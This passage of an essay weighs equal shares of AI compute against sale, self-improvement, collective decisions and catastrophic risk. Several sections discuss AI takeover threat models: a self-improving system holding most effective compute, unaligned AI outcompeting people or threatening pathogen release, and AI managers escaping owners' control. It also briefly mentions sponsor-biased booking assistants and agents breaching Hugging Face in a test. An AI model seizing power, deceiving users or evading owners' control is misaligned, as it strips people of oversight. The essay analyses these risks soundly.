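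Equal shares can also be tiny. In Altman's example, each person gets a billion tokens a year, while 12 quintillion go to the ordinary economy. A company that controlled a thousandth of those 12 quintillion would have as many tokens as 12 million people. These people would be equal to one another, but partly in the sense that Dworkin called the subjects of a dictatorship equal.

The problem could become much worse if AI systems start to improve themselves. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving system focused on efficiency might in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity. It could then be more powerful than everyone else combined while running on only a fraction of the world's compute. To prevent this, he wants people to direct most of the intelligence. AI companies would devote enough compute to self-improvement to stay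 competitive and still keep the promised "significant majority" for people's own goals.

People may have a majority of the compute but only a small minority of the intelligence. Zuckerberg gives no exact figure, so suppose there are 100 units of compute, of which the self-improving system gets 20 and people get 80. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient and the gain isn't shared, its 20 units are equivalent to 2,000, while people still have 80. The system then has 2,000 of the 2,080 effective units, or about 96%.

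People would keep a majority only if the system held less than 1% of the compute. At exactly 1%, its single unit would accomplish as much as 100 of the others, and everyone else would have only 99. A company that used such a small portion for self-improvement probably couldn't stay competitive with rivals that used more, so the two halves of Zuckerberg's plan may conflict.

People's share of the effective total depends largely on whether the system keeps the gain to itself. If everyone can use its improvements, people's 80 units do the work of 8,000, restoring their share to 80%. Their 80 units would match the system's 2,000 if their compute became only 25 times as efficient.

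Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, which gives some reason to expect that improvements would spread. But even copying this quick would not protect people from a system that improved fast enough. Suppose that people always use the methods the system was using two months earlier. If the system's efficiency doubles every two months, it is twice as efficient as they are, and with 20% of the compute it has a third of the total effective compute. If its efficiency doubles every month, it is four times as efficient and has half. If its efficiency rises tenfold every month, it is 100 times as efficient and again has 96%.

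Zuckerberg offers the factor of 100 only as a theoretical possibility, and nobody knows whether such a gain is achievable. Impact also depends on more than intelligence. A system with 96% of the effective compute would still have to wait for cells to grow in a laboratory, and to build a factory it would need land, machines and legal permission. People could keep a lot of power by controlling these.

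Zuckerberg also suggests that several companies might develop self-improving systems at about the same time, so that none dominated. That would be better than having only one, but the balance would be between companies or their systems. If three of them each had 32% of the effective total, people would share the remaining 4%.

A scheme of equal shares could guard against this by promising people a portion of effective capacity instead of the chips. For example, the law could require that people's share run on the most efficient methods any company uses, including unreleased ones. The 80 units would then keep their value. But companies would have to reveal valuable secrets, and an inspector would need to know about a new method almost as soon as the system discovered it.

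### Whether enough would be enough

Defenders of equal shares can give up the claim about equal impact and still have a good case. They can argue that having enough AI, and being sure of keeping it, matters more than having the same amount as everyone else. For example, a man who wants to understand a letter from his hospital is no worse off because a bank has a better model. Bengtson and Nielsen raise a similar question about politics when they ask whether people need an equal say or only enough of one.

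Project Deal provides some support for this view. People with Haiku got worse prices than people with Opus, but they still sold things they didn't need and bought things they wanted. In Anthropic's survey of participants, 46% said they would pay for a service like this. Someone with a weak agent may therefore be much better off than someone with none, even if she loses a couple of dollars per deal to people with stronger ones.

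The existing alternatives are not equal either. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequality people already live with. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. For instance, an agent that compares fifty shops weakens a platform that decides which three its customers see first, even if better agents exist.

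Sen's objection makes it harder to say what the minimum should be. If the aim is for everyone to be able to do certain things, such as deal with a tax office, the blind man and the Burmese speaker should get larger allowances. A struggling shopkeeper may need a person to help her decide which advice to follow. Such help is expensive. The Kenyan adviser cost a few dollars per owner, according to Otis and colleagues, while most business training programmes cost hundreds. Somebody would also have to decide who qualifies for extra, and equal shares are attractive partly because they avoid such decisions.

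When people use AI to compete with each other, how much each person needs depends on how much their opponent has. One answer is to guarantee everyone a minimum and require equal shares only in contests that decide something important. A court could require both sides to use the same model with the same amount of compute, much as some sports limit what teams may spend. Richer litigants could still use more AI to prepare before the trial, but the rule would at least cover the agents' work during it.

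A secure minimum is least convincing when one system has nearly all the effective capacity. In the calculation above, people still have 80 units when the system reaches 2,000, and those units are as useful as before for reading letters and running shops. But people keep them only as long as whoever directs the other 96% of the capacity allows it.

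## What happens when shares can be sold, saved or lost

A share of AI is *transferable* if its holder may sell it, lend it or give it away, and *non-transferable* if only the holder may use it. Suppose a hundred people each receive an hour of AI time a day. One of them, a potter, would use hers to tidy her accounts, which is worth 10 cents to her. The same hour is worth $1 to a medical laboratory. If she sells it for 50 cents, she gains 40 cents and the laboratory gains 50. A ban on sales would prevent these gains every day. But if ninety people sell to the laboratory, it directs 90 of the 100 hours. The AI time is then far from equally divided, and the sellers have only the money they were paid for their shares.

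A ban is also hard to define. It can stop the potter from handing over her hour, but the laboratory could still pay her to run the job it wants. To prevent that, the law would have to stop people from earning money with their AI, which is one of the main reasons they would want it.

### Nozick's basketball player

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that a distribution is just if free exchange among consenting adults produced it from a just starting point, however unequal it has become. In his best-known example, people begin with whatever distribution the reader considers fair, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch him, and he ends the season with $250,000. The new distribution is no longer equal, but Nozick asks how it could be unjust if everyone moved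 to it voluntarily.

As Essential Scholars (2023) explain in a guide to Nozick, people who dislike basketball still have everything they had before, and the fans got the games they paid for. Anyone who objects to the resulting distribution, D2, would have to forbid people to use their shares as they choose. The argument is especially awkward for supporters of divided control, because a person who is free to direct her own share may well want to sell it to the highest bidder.

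The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered Nozick in a 1977 essay, reprinted as *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain: How Patterns Preserve Liberty*. He argued that people who take no part in an exchange can still lose by it, because what they can do with their holdings depends partly on how much others hold. If a million people each give a film-maker an hour of AI time, everyone else can ignore her films. But if they give the hours to a property company, its tenants will face a much stronger opponent in court, even though they weren't involved in the exchange.

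Nozick's principle led him to think that a free system would let adults sell themselves into slavery. Most people disagree, so they accept that some things should not be for sale. They only need to decide whether a share of AI is one of them.

### Tobin's unsaleable goods

The economist James Tobin defended such exceptions in his 1970 article *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*. His view, which he called *specific egalitarianism*, was that certain scarce goods should be distributed less unequally than people's ability to pay for them. Votes were his clearest case. Arthur Okun recalls in *Rights and Dollars*, a chapter first published in 1975, that Tobin joked that any good second-year graduate student in economics could prove that selling votes benefits both buyer and seller. Tobin still supported the ban on selling votes because a market in them would concentrate political power among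 the rich.

The error in the student's proof is the step from one sale to many. Suppose a developer wants a rule that would earn him $8,000 and cost each of a hundred voters $100. He needs 51 votes. Each voter thinks her own vote is unlikely to decide the matter, so she accepts $5 for it. The developer pays $255 and gets his rule. Each seller ends up $95 worse off, and the other 49 voters lose $100 each. Each seller thought the sale was sensible because the price of a single vote did not reflect what a majority of votes could do.

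Okun doubts that harm to third parties explains the ban on trading votes. He also considers a broader reason, drawn from his teacher Karl Polanyi, that equal rights protect people from the market, which would dominate them if money could buy everything. But his own example of the fire brigade shows how harm to others can justify a ban. Nobody may give up the right to call the fire brigade in return for a tax cut, because a fire could spread to the neighbours. A society might similarly stop people from selling the small amount of AI time they need to keep their devices secure, since criminals could use a hijacked computer to attack others.

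Selling an hour of AI time is therefore sometimes a private matter, like selling a loaf of bread, but it can also affect everyone, like selling a vote. When the potter sells an hour that goes to drug research, nobody else has much reason to object. But if one buyer could get enough hours to dominate everybody else, she is helping to sell something that does not belong to her alone. A limit on how much any one buyer may hold addresses this problem more precisely than a ban on selling. If no buyer could hold more than five of the hundred hours, the potter could still find a customer. Officials would have to catch buyers who hid behind several companies, but they would not have to watch a hundred small sellers.

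Tobin wanted to ration only some goods equally. In a retrospective, Dimand (2003) describes Tobin's programme as combining cash payments to poor people with an equal distribution of essential goods outside the market. A scheme for AI could similarly let people sell most of their AI time but require them to keep some for legal help or dealing with the government, much as Krier's vouchers pay only for certain services.

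### Three historical divisions

Russia tried saleable shares in October 1992, when the government began offering every citizen, including children, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Nearly all of the country's 148 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it in an investment fund or sell it for cash. Consumer prices rose more than twentyfold that year, so many families needed food more than shares, and few could tell which factories were worth owning. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and others entrusted theirs to funds that later collapsed or disappeared.

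Ownership became highly concentrated. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated in 2005 that 22 business groups controlled about two-fifths of sales in the industries they studied. The resale of vouchers was only one cause, and banning it would not have prevented two others. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms, and they ended up with most of the stock in a typical firm. Then, from 1995, the government handed stakes in some of its best oil and metals companies to a few bankers through auctions with little real competition.

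The Russian scheme is the closest of the three in form to universal basic compute, because everyone suddenly received an equal, tradable claim on something they found hard to value. It suggests that people who are short of money will sell first and at low prices. It also shows that a sale can be final, because no second voucher came the following year. But a voucher bought a lasting piece of a company, while somebody who sells today's hour of AI time may get another tomorrow.

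Many Native American tribes held their land in common when the Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the American president to divide their reservations into individual plots without their consent. The head of a family usually received 160 acres, and other people received less. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. After that, the owner received full title and had to pay tax on the land. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent.

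Tribal holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Of the 90 million acres lost, the government disposed of about 60 million as "surplus" left over after people had received their plots. Most of that went to settlers. Individual owners sold most of the rest, and some lost their land because they couldn't pay the new taxes.

Most of the loss therefore happened outside the individual shares. Someone offered an equal share of AI should ask what happens to the undivided capacity, such as the 12 quintillion tokens that Altman's example leaves to the ordinary economy. Taxes matter too, and the running costs of chips could likewise force an owner to sell chips she wanted to keep. The case is weaker evidence about free exchange, because the government imposed the division and wanted much of the land for settlers.

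Plots that stayed in trust tended to gain more owners with each generation, because heirs usually inherited joint interests in them. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract worth $8,000 that had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. AI shares could avoid this if they ended at death and every new person received a fresh one.

Alaska offers the best evidence that limits on sale can work. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 transferred about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Each eligible person received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received 100 in a village corporation. Nobody could sell them for twenty years. As the ban neared its end, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and so gain the land. Congress changed the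 law in 1988 so that the ban would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so.

The restriction has kept outsiders from taking over the corporations for half a century, but it has drawbacks. A shareholder who needs money for an operation can't sell her shares. Children born after the law passed received no shares at first, although several corporations later voted to issue some to them. Inheritance has also made holdings less equal, because one person may inherit from several relatives and another from none.

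The shareholders elect directors who manage the land for everyone, rather than each directing a piece of it, which is much closer to pooled control. The Alaska example is therefore more direct evidence for a ban on selling stakes in a public AI fund than for a ban on selling hours of compute. A shareholder who can't sell still receives dividends, but the potter gets nothing from an hour that she has no use for and can't sell.

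### Copying the best strategy

People might also fall behind without selling anything, because others get more out of their shares and invest the gains. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to hope that this need not happen. He was concerned with an *unaligned* AI, one that does not pursue people's goals.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose also that the people are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and that every group has an equally capable AI that follows its wishes. Each group can then do whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money by trading, a group's AI can trade in the same way and give the group the money. By symmetry, each of the hundred players should expect to end up with 1%, so people should expect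 to keep 99% in total.

The argument depends on the premise the essay is named after. For every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size must have a matching strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", which they can use for whatever they later decide they want. Christiano treats this as an assumption for the sake of argument and lists ways it could be false.

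Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return on their wealth, so each person's fraction of the total stays the same. If the same held for AI shares, people who started with equal shares could stay equal without any ban on sales. But an unequal start would also persist, and a family with a thousand times its neighbour's capital would keep that advantage indefinitely.

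The assumption would most obviously fail if people did not know how to build an AI that is both loyal and as capable as the unaligned one. They would then have to use a weaker system or trust one that might betray them. The booking assistants that favoured a sponsor's flights are a small-scale example of this problem.

People also want to enjoy some of their resources now, while an unaligned AI might invest everything. Suppose a hundred players have one unit each and can earn 10% a year. If 99 of them reinvest everything and one spends half her earnings, her share of the total falls from 1% to about 0.4% in twenty years and keeps falling. She would do better in the long run to spend half her unit at once and leave the other half to grow untouched, which would keep her share at about 0.5%. Christiano has something like this in mind when he suggests counting only the part of people's preferences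 that concerns the long term. The AI then gains a one-time advantage that doesn't compound. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Wei Dai calls this "too glib", because even a single loss of that kind could deprive people of much of what they would value on reflection.

People are also vulnerable because they have bodies. An AI that can run in any data centre could threaten to release a pathogen, and its victims could not make the same threat in return. Greater wealth would not make them safer if they still needed a habitable environment to survive.

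Christiano also worries that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Dai thinks such mistakes would be damaging with obedient AIs, because an AI that respects its user's errors will lose to one that makes none. Christiano replies that people need not give narrow orders, such as to start a car company. They could tell the AI to make money and keep them in control of it, and leave the strategy to the AI. Dai objects that this switches between a narrow kind of obedience, which is easier to call safe, and a broad kind, which can compete. The objection has force because an AI free to choose any strategy that keeps its user in control must also judge whether she is in control, and the user may be unable to check that judgment.

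The assumption is also about groups of similar size. A person with an equal share, one eight-billionth of the world's compute, cannot copy a company that builds its own chip factory. A minority cannot always copy a majority either. If sixty of the hundred people love medicine and help only each other, each has 59 possible partners, while each of the forty art-lovers who does the same has 39.

Banning sales to protect people's shares can also prevent them from keeping up. Someone whose hour expires at midnight can't invest it or exchange it for chips, which may be what the most successful players are doing.

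### Whether owners would stay in control

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people could own all the capital at the start of an AI economy and still lose control of it peacefully. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution but was at best a minor force within one or two centuries. Factories earned more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms in which the landowners had no stake. Landowners could not simply raise rents to capture the profits, because a landlord who understood only farming did not know what a site was worth to an industrialist.

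The comparison shows that owning the capital of an earlier era is a poor guarantee of future wealth, and Millidge expects AI to create kinds of capital that people cannot yet recognise. But the aristocrats did not have advisers as good as the industrialists' advisers. If Christiano's assumption holds, people's own AIs would notice new opportunities as soon as anyone else's. Some landowners also did very well without great foresight. The Grosvenor family, which owned fields that became part of central London, is still among the richest in Britain.

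Millidge makes a more general argument that the original owners' portion must shrink unless they capture all new wealth, because whatever leaks to AIs that own property themselves becomes capital that earns more. Suppose people start with all 100 units of wealth, the economy doubles in each round, and 1% of what their capital produces leaks to these AIs. After one round people have 199 of 200 units, or 99.5%. Their portion would take about 138 doublings to fall to half, which is far more growth than anyone could expect. If half of the new wealth leaks instead, people have 75% after one round and less than 6% after ten. Millidge's conclusion is alarming because the leak may be large. He thinks that established owners have probably captured less than half of new wealth in past periods of growth.

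The calculation also assumes that no wealth returns from the AIs to people. If a government took 10% of the new wealth that the AIs' own capital produced and gave it to people, people's portion would stop falling at one-sixth, even with the larger leak. At 50%, it would settle at half. Regular redistribution can therefore stop the decline, which the original ownership can't do, as long as people can still collect the tax.

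Millidge raises another problem that would remain even if nothing leaked. Owners often have little control over the people who manage their companies, because managers know and care more about the particular business. AI managers would work faster and be harder to follow, so people might lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership. A person who directs her own hour of compute is less exposed to this risk than a shareholder, unless she leaves the decisions to an agent she doesn't understand.

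Millidge thinks people might live in great abundance while their fraction of the economy shrank towards zero. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied on the forum LessWrong that such a peaceful decline need not be bad if AIs deserve to inherit the future as human children do. Similarly, few people now regret that the aristocracy lost its dominance. But the aristocrats' descendants still have votes and the protection of the law, and nothing guarantees that people would get the same from AIs. Anyone who supports equal shares because they want people to direct AI will also see losing control as bad, even if people live comfortably.

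### A permanent slice or a yearly allowance

The danger of losing a share depends heavily on whether people receive it once or every year. Suppose again that a hundred people share 100 units of capacity, and that total capacity doubles annually. If each person gets one unit permanently, their share falls from 1% of the total to 0.03% after five years. If a law instead divides half of each year's capacity equally, everyone gets 0.5% every year. A newborn can also receive the yearly allowance, whereas the permanent units already have owners.

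An allowance also makes selling much less dangerous. The potter who sells this year's hours gets new ones next year, and can keep those if she regrets the sale. But she loses this protection if she is allowed to sell future years' hours, because a moneylender could offer her a lump sum for the next thirty years. American law deals with a similar risk in Social Security, the public pension. Pensioners may spend each payment as they like, but they can't legally sign away their right to later ones. The same rule for AI would let people sell this year's hours but not those of future years.

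Saving is harder to allow than selling. Chip time cannot be stored, so a person who saves an hour receives a claim on somebody else's future hour. If thirty people each save their daily hour for thirty days and then spend everything on the same day, they will claim 900 hours from chips that can supply 100. The scheme would need an expiry date on saved hours or a limit on withdrawals. People who wanted to save for longer could sell their hours and keep the money.

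The disadvantage of an allowance is that somebody has to renew it. Many constitutions forbid the state to seize property without compensation, but a legislature can often reduce a yearly benefit by passing a budget. Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, which would favour the allowance for some time. But even politicians who answer to voters may cut it. Alaska pays its residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, halved it to $1,022 to help close a budget deficit. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the full amount, but the legislature then declined to pay it.

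## Decisions about AI that cannot be divided

A decision is *indivisible* if one answer has to apply to everyone it affects. If a hundred people each have an hour of AI time, each person can decide how to use their own hour. But they can't each decide separately how many hours there are to share, or whether a company should publish a model that anyone can then copy.

Many decisions about AI can be only partly divided. A user and the company that supplies her AI agent can agree on who pays if it books the wrong flight. But if the agent crashes a restaurant's booking system, the restaurant's owner hasn't agreed to anything, so the law has to determine whether the user, the company or the restaurant bears the loss. If each user could choose the rule for her own agent, most would presumably let the restaurant pay.

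| Decision | What people can settle separately | What needs one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to train | Which finished model to use | What goes into a model that many people share |
| What agents may do | Whether an agent bargains hard or politely | Whether agents may pose as human when they phone strangers |
| Who is liable | How a user and her supplier split a cost | Who compensates a stranger |
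| How large a share is | What to do with it | The total, and how many people divide it |
| What to hold back | Whether to use a function that is on offer | Whether anyone may use it, and how much capacity stays outside the shares |

One person's share of AI would be far too small to train a leading model, which needs thousands of chips working together for weeks. People could combine their shares, but they would then have to agree on the model's design, including which languages it learns and which requests it refuses.

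Decisions to hold something back are especially hard to leave to individuals, because one person who disagrees can undo them. Suppose ten companies each have a model with a dangerous function, and publishing any of the models would be a mistake. Each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. If each decides for itself, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a majority vote binds them all, at least six have to make the mistake, and the chance of publication falls to about one in 7,000. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of voting, because it assumes independent errors, and companies that read the same research will often be wrong together.

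Even Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone their own agent includes some decisions that apply to everyone. In his essay for Meta, he writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole judge of how superintelligence is deployed. So he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He would like to see a similar arrangement across the industry. The people who use the agents would have no vote on the criteria.

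### Choosing the rule of division

People cannot choose the size of their shares separately, because their choices may add up to more AI time than is available. If each of a hundred people claims 72 minutes a day, together they claim 120 hours from chips that supply only 100 hours.

People can disagree about what an equal split should make equal. Suppose the hundred live in 40 households. A man who lives alone gets one hour if the shares go to individuals and two and a half if they go to households. A family of five gets five hours under the first rule and two and a half under the second. Both rules are equal in a sense, and each person has a selfish reason to prefer one of them.

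A share also includes rights against other people, which somebody has to define. Krier, who would leave most conflicts to bargaining between agents, asks whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Bargaining can begin from either, but who pays whom depends on the starting point. If people have a right to send machine-written messages, recipients must pay them to stop, whereas if people have a right to be left alone, the senders must pay. Krier calls setting the starting point "a normative, collective choice". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics.

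The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for a long time, some for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that successful communities tended to define clearly what they shared and who was entitled to use it, and to let most of the people affected take part in changing the rules. For shared compute, he writes, the community would have to settle the size of the pool and who belongs to it.

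Voting doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a vote also needs rules about who may take part and how large a majority must be. Countries take these rules from their constitutions, but eight billion people dividing the world's compute have no equivalent.

### A thousand people and their common safety

Even with equal shares, people may use AI in ways that leave everyone worse off. Suppose 1,000 people each hold one unit of AI. A unit is worth 1 to an owner who keeps it for herself. A unit used for shared safety, such as finding flaws in software that they all use, produces benefits worth 5 in total, or 0.005 per person.

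If one of them spends her unit on safety, she gives up 1 and gets back 0.005, while the other 999 gain 4.995 between them. This is true however many others contribute, so if everyone thinks only of themselves, everyone keeps their unit and ends up with 1. If everyone had contributed, each would have had 1,000 × 0.005, or 5.

Even if most people contribute, each person is still tempted to keep their own unit. If the other 999 all spend their units on safety, the dentist gets 4.995 from their contributions and 1 from the unit she keeps, for a total of 5.995, while each of them gets only 4.995.

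Real people are less selfish than this. In a 1995 survey of laboratory experiments, the economist John Ledyard found that people typically start by contributing about half of what would be best for the group, then contribute less as the game is repeated. Goodwill may therefore be enough to pay for a single repair but not for safety work that must continue for decades.

In 1968, the biologist Garrett Hardin used the same logic to argue that herders will ruin a pasture open to everyone, because each herder who adds an animal gets all the profit and bears only a fraction of the damage. According to Garrido-Merchán, Ostrom replied that Hardin had confused a pasture open to everyone with one that a community governs. The communities she studied avoided ruin by watching how members used the resource and punishing violations, mildly at first. They didn't need private ownership or a distant government,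 but they did need common rules, so her evidence doesn't show that people can look after a shared resource by each deciding alone.

A vote solves the problem if all 1,000 people benefit equally. They would all support a rule that everyone must contribute, because it raises what each person has from 1 to 5. Voting works less well when the benefits are uneven. If 400 people receive all the benefit, the rule gives each of them 12.5, but the other 600 lose 1 each and vote it down. A majority can also approve a wasteful project. Suppose each unit spent on a different project is worth 0.0015 to each of 501 people and nothing to the rest. If everyone has to contribute, the 501 get about 1.5 each and vote yes, although the project uses 1,000 units and is worth only about 750.

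Private agreements might do better in some of these cases, if people could reach them easily enough. For example, the 400 could pay the 600 to contribute and still be much better off.

### Sen's two readers

In the safety example, people lose because they neglect something they all want. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that freedom can leave everyone dissatisfied even in matters that seem private. He thought a liberal society should let people choose whether to sleep on their back or their belly, even if most of their neighbours want to decide for them. He asked whether such freedoms are compatible with the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

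His example was *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people considered obscene. There is one copy and two possible readers, whom he called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, because the thought amuses him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

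Suppose each person may decide whether he reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society should rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so society should rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Lewd therefore reads the book, but both men would prefer Prude to read it instead. If society also follows this unanimous preference, it ranks "Prude" above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude", which is a cycle.

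Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can work for every set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. Letting people direct their own shares of AI can therefore lead to an outcome when everyone would prefer a different one.

The two readers are unusually meddlesome, but ordinary competition can produce the same conflict. Suppose two students are competing for a scholarship, and each may decide whether to use AI to write an essay. Each would most like to be the only one who uses it, and would least like to be the only one who doesn't. Both would rather that neither used it than that both did, because their chances are the same either way and they would like to write their own essays. But each student does better by using AI whatever the other does, so both use it, even though they would both prefer that neither did.

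The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued against Sen that personal liberty doesn't extend to choices that affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that this rule would protect a person's freedom only while nobody objected, and he called such liberalism an "empty box". A right to direct an hour of AI time would be just as empty if it lapsed whenever a neighbour disliked the poem the AI wrote.

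A more promising reply is that people can trade their rights. In an essay for Econlib, the economist Pedro Schwartz argues that private property removes the circularity. If Lewd owns the only copy of the book, he can sell it unread to Prude for a high price, and Prude can lock it away. Both men prefer this deal to Lewd reading the book. They could also sign a contract in which Prude promises to read it and Lewd promises not to.

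Such contracts may be hard to enforce without destroying the privacy the rights protect. Lewd would have to check that Prude was reading the book and not just turning the pages. The students could promise each other not to use AI, but each would need access to the other's computer to check. Schwartz's sale avoids this problem because Prude does not care what Lewd does with the money. But the sale is possible only because there is a single copy of the book to lock away, and nobody can buy up every copy of a published model.

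Other critics object to Sen's description of rights. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* describes a view on which a right is a set of permitted actions rather than a power to decide how society ranks outcomes. Prude and Lewd may each read or refuse, their rights never clash, and the outcome is whatever follows from their choices. This removes the logical contradiction, but as that account acknowledges, everybody may still dislike the result. Zamora Bonilla describes a 2019 proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can conflict with unanimity even under more sophisticated assumptions than Sen's.

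In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) accepted part of the criticism. He distinguished between being in charge of a private choice and getting what one wants in private life, and agreed that his original theorem had dealt only with getting what one wants. He still thought both mattered. To resolve the conflict, he suggested asking people how much weight their wishes about one another's lives should have. Prude might hate the thought of Lewd having the book but not want society to act on that feeling. The students, by contrast, could reasonably want a rule against using AI, because each student's use affects the other's chances.

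Sen's theorem is therefore a poor reason to vote on what people may read. A prudish majority could ban the book, which is the kind of interference Sen wanted to prevent.

### Eight billion holders

Most societies can tolerate dissatisfaction with a novel for the sake of freedom, but the harm would be much greater if one person's share of AI were enough to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 8 billion people and a probability of one in a billion each, the expected number of catastrophes is eight a year, and the chance of at least one is 99.97%. At one in ten billion, the chance is about 55% in one year and more than 99.9% over ten years. For the yearly chance to stay at 1%, the average person's risk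 would have to be about one in 800 billion.

In practice, the risks would be correlated. People copy one another and join violent groups, and a fault in a popular model could mislead millions of users on the same day. For the same average risk, clustering makes a year without any catastrophe more likely. At a yearly risk of one in ten billion per person, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.8 a year. If they always came in clusters of eight, there would be only 0.1 clusters a year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would fall from 55% to about 10%. But a year with a cluster would have eight catastrophes.

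Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the calculation shows that making nearly everyone trustworthy is not enough, because the danger comes from the rarest people and there are so many holders. It also shows why restrictions are tempting. If only 10,000 licensed people could use a dangerous function, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a thousand times the earlier one-in-a-billion figure, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1%.

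The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger a "black ball". He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. His *vulnerable world hypothesis*, quoted in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. States would have to become much better at stopping individuals before they act, and the world would have to become much better at making decisions together.

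The hypothesis does not imply that AI, or any invention so far, is a black ball. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. A government able to stop every dangerous individual could also stop its political opponents. Restricting AI therefore replaces a risk from eight billion people with a risk from the few who enforce the restriction. The calculation above leaves out the second risk.

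Altman shares this concern. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), he warned that people who are nervous about AI may want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so leave control with a handful of people. He also wanted society's choices to steer the technology, which would allow restrictions as long as the public had a say in them.

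### Zuckerberg's cybersecurity argument

Zuckerberg argues that giving everyone powerful AI can itself be a protection. In his essay for Meta, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligence skilled at cybersecurity and can break into almost any computer system. But if everyone has one, he expects all systems to become safer than they are today, because people's AIs will find and repair the flaws.

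AI could help defenders even if attackers have the same model, provided that the defenders act first and the attackers don't search longer than they did. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the model finds the same 90 for anyone who uses it. If the defender repairs those 90 first, an attacker with the same model finds nothing, because it misses the same ten flaws. An attacker with a different model that also finds 90% of the flaws, but not the same ones, can expect to find nine of the remaining ten.

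Defenders often don't fix a flaw before attackers use it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used two months earlier. Hospitals can be slow to update because they have to test whether their equipment will still work. An AI could speed up the testing, but it could also help criminals use each newly announced flaw within hours.

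Zuckerberg argues that open-source software has historically proved more secure because anyone can inspect the code, so more people look for flaws. But the Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about two years in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the world's web traffic. Many people could have found it, but hardly anybody was looking. Finding it was a public good, like the safety work in the example of the thousand people. Cheap AI would make looking for flaws much easier, which is a good argument for Zuckerberg's side, but somebody would still have to use their share of AI to do it.

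Recent evidence does not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, according to results announced in August 2025. This was encouraging for defenders, but it also suggests that flaws are easier to find than to repair, and attackers only need to find them. AI has since improved a great deal for both purposes.

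Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used openly available models to repair flaws after a security incident. But the incident also shows that AI can help attackers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had helped break into Hugging Face during a test in July.

In the long run, Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code *verifiably secure*, meaning that a mathematical proof rules out certain kinds of flaw. Defenders would then have a lasting advantage, because attackers could not use extra computing power to find flaws that don't exist. But proofs cover only what someone thought to specify, and they don't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

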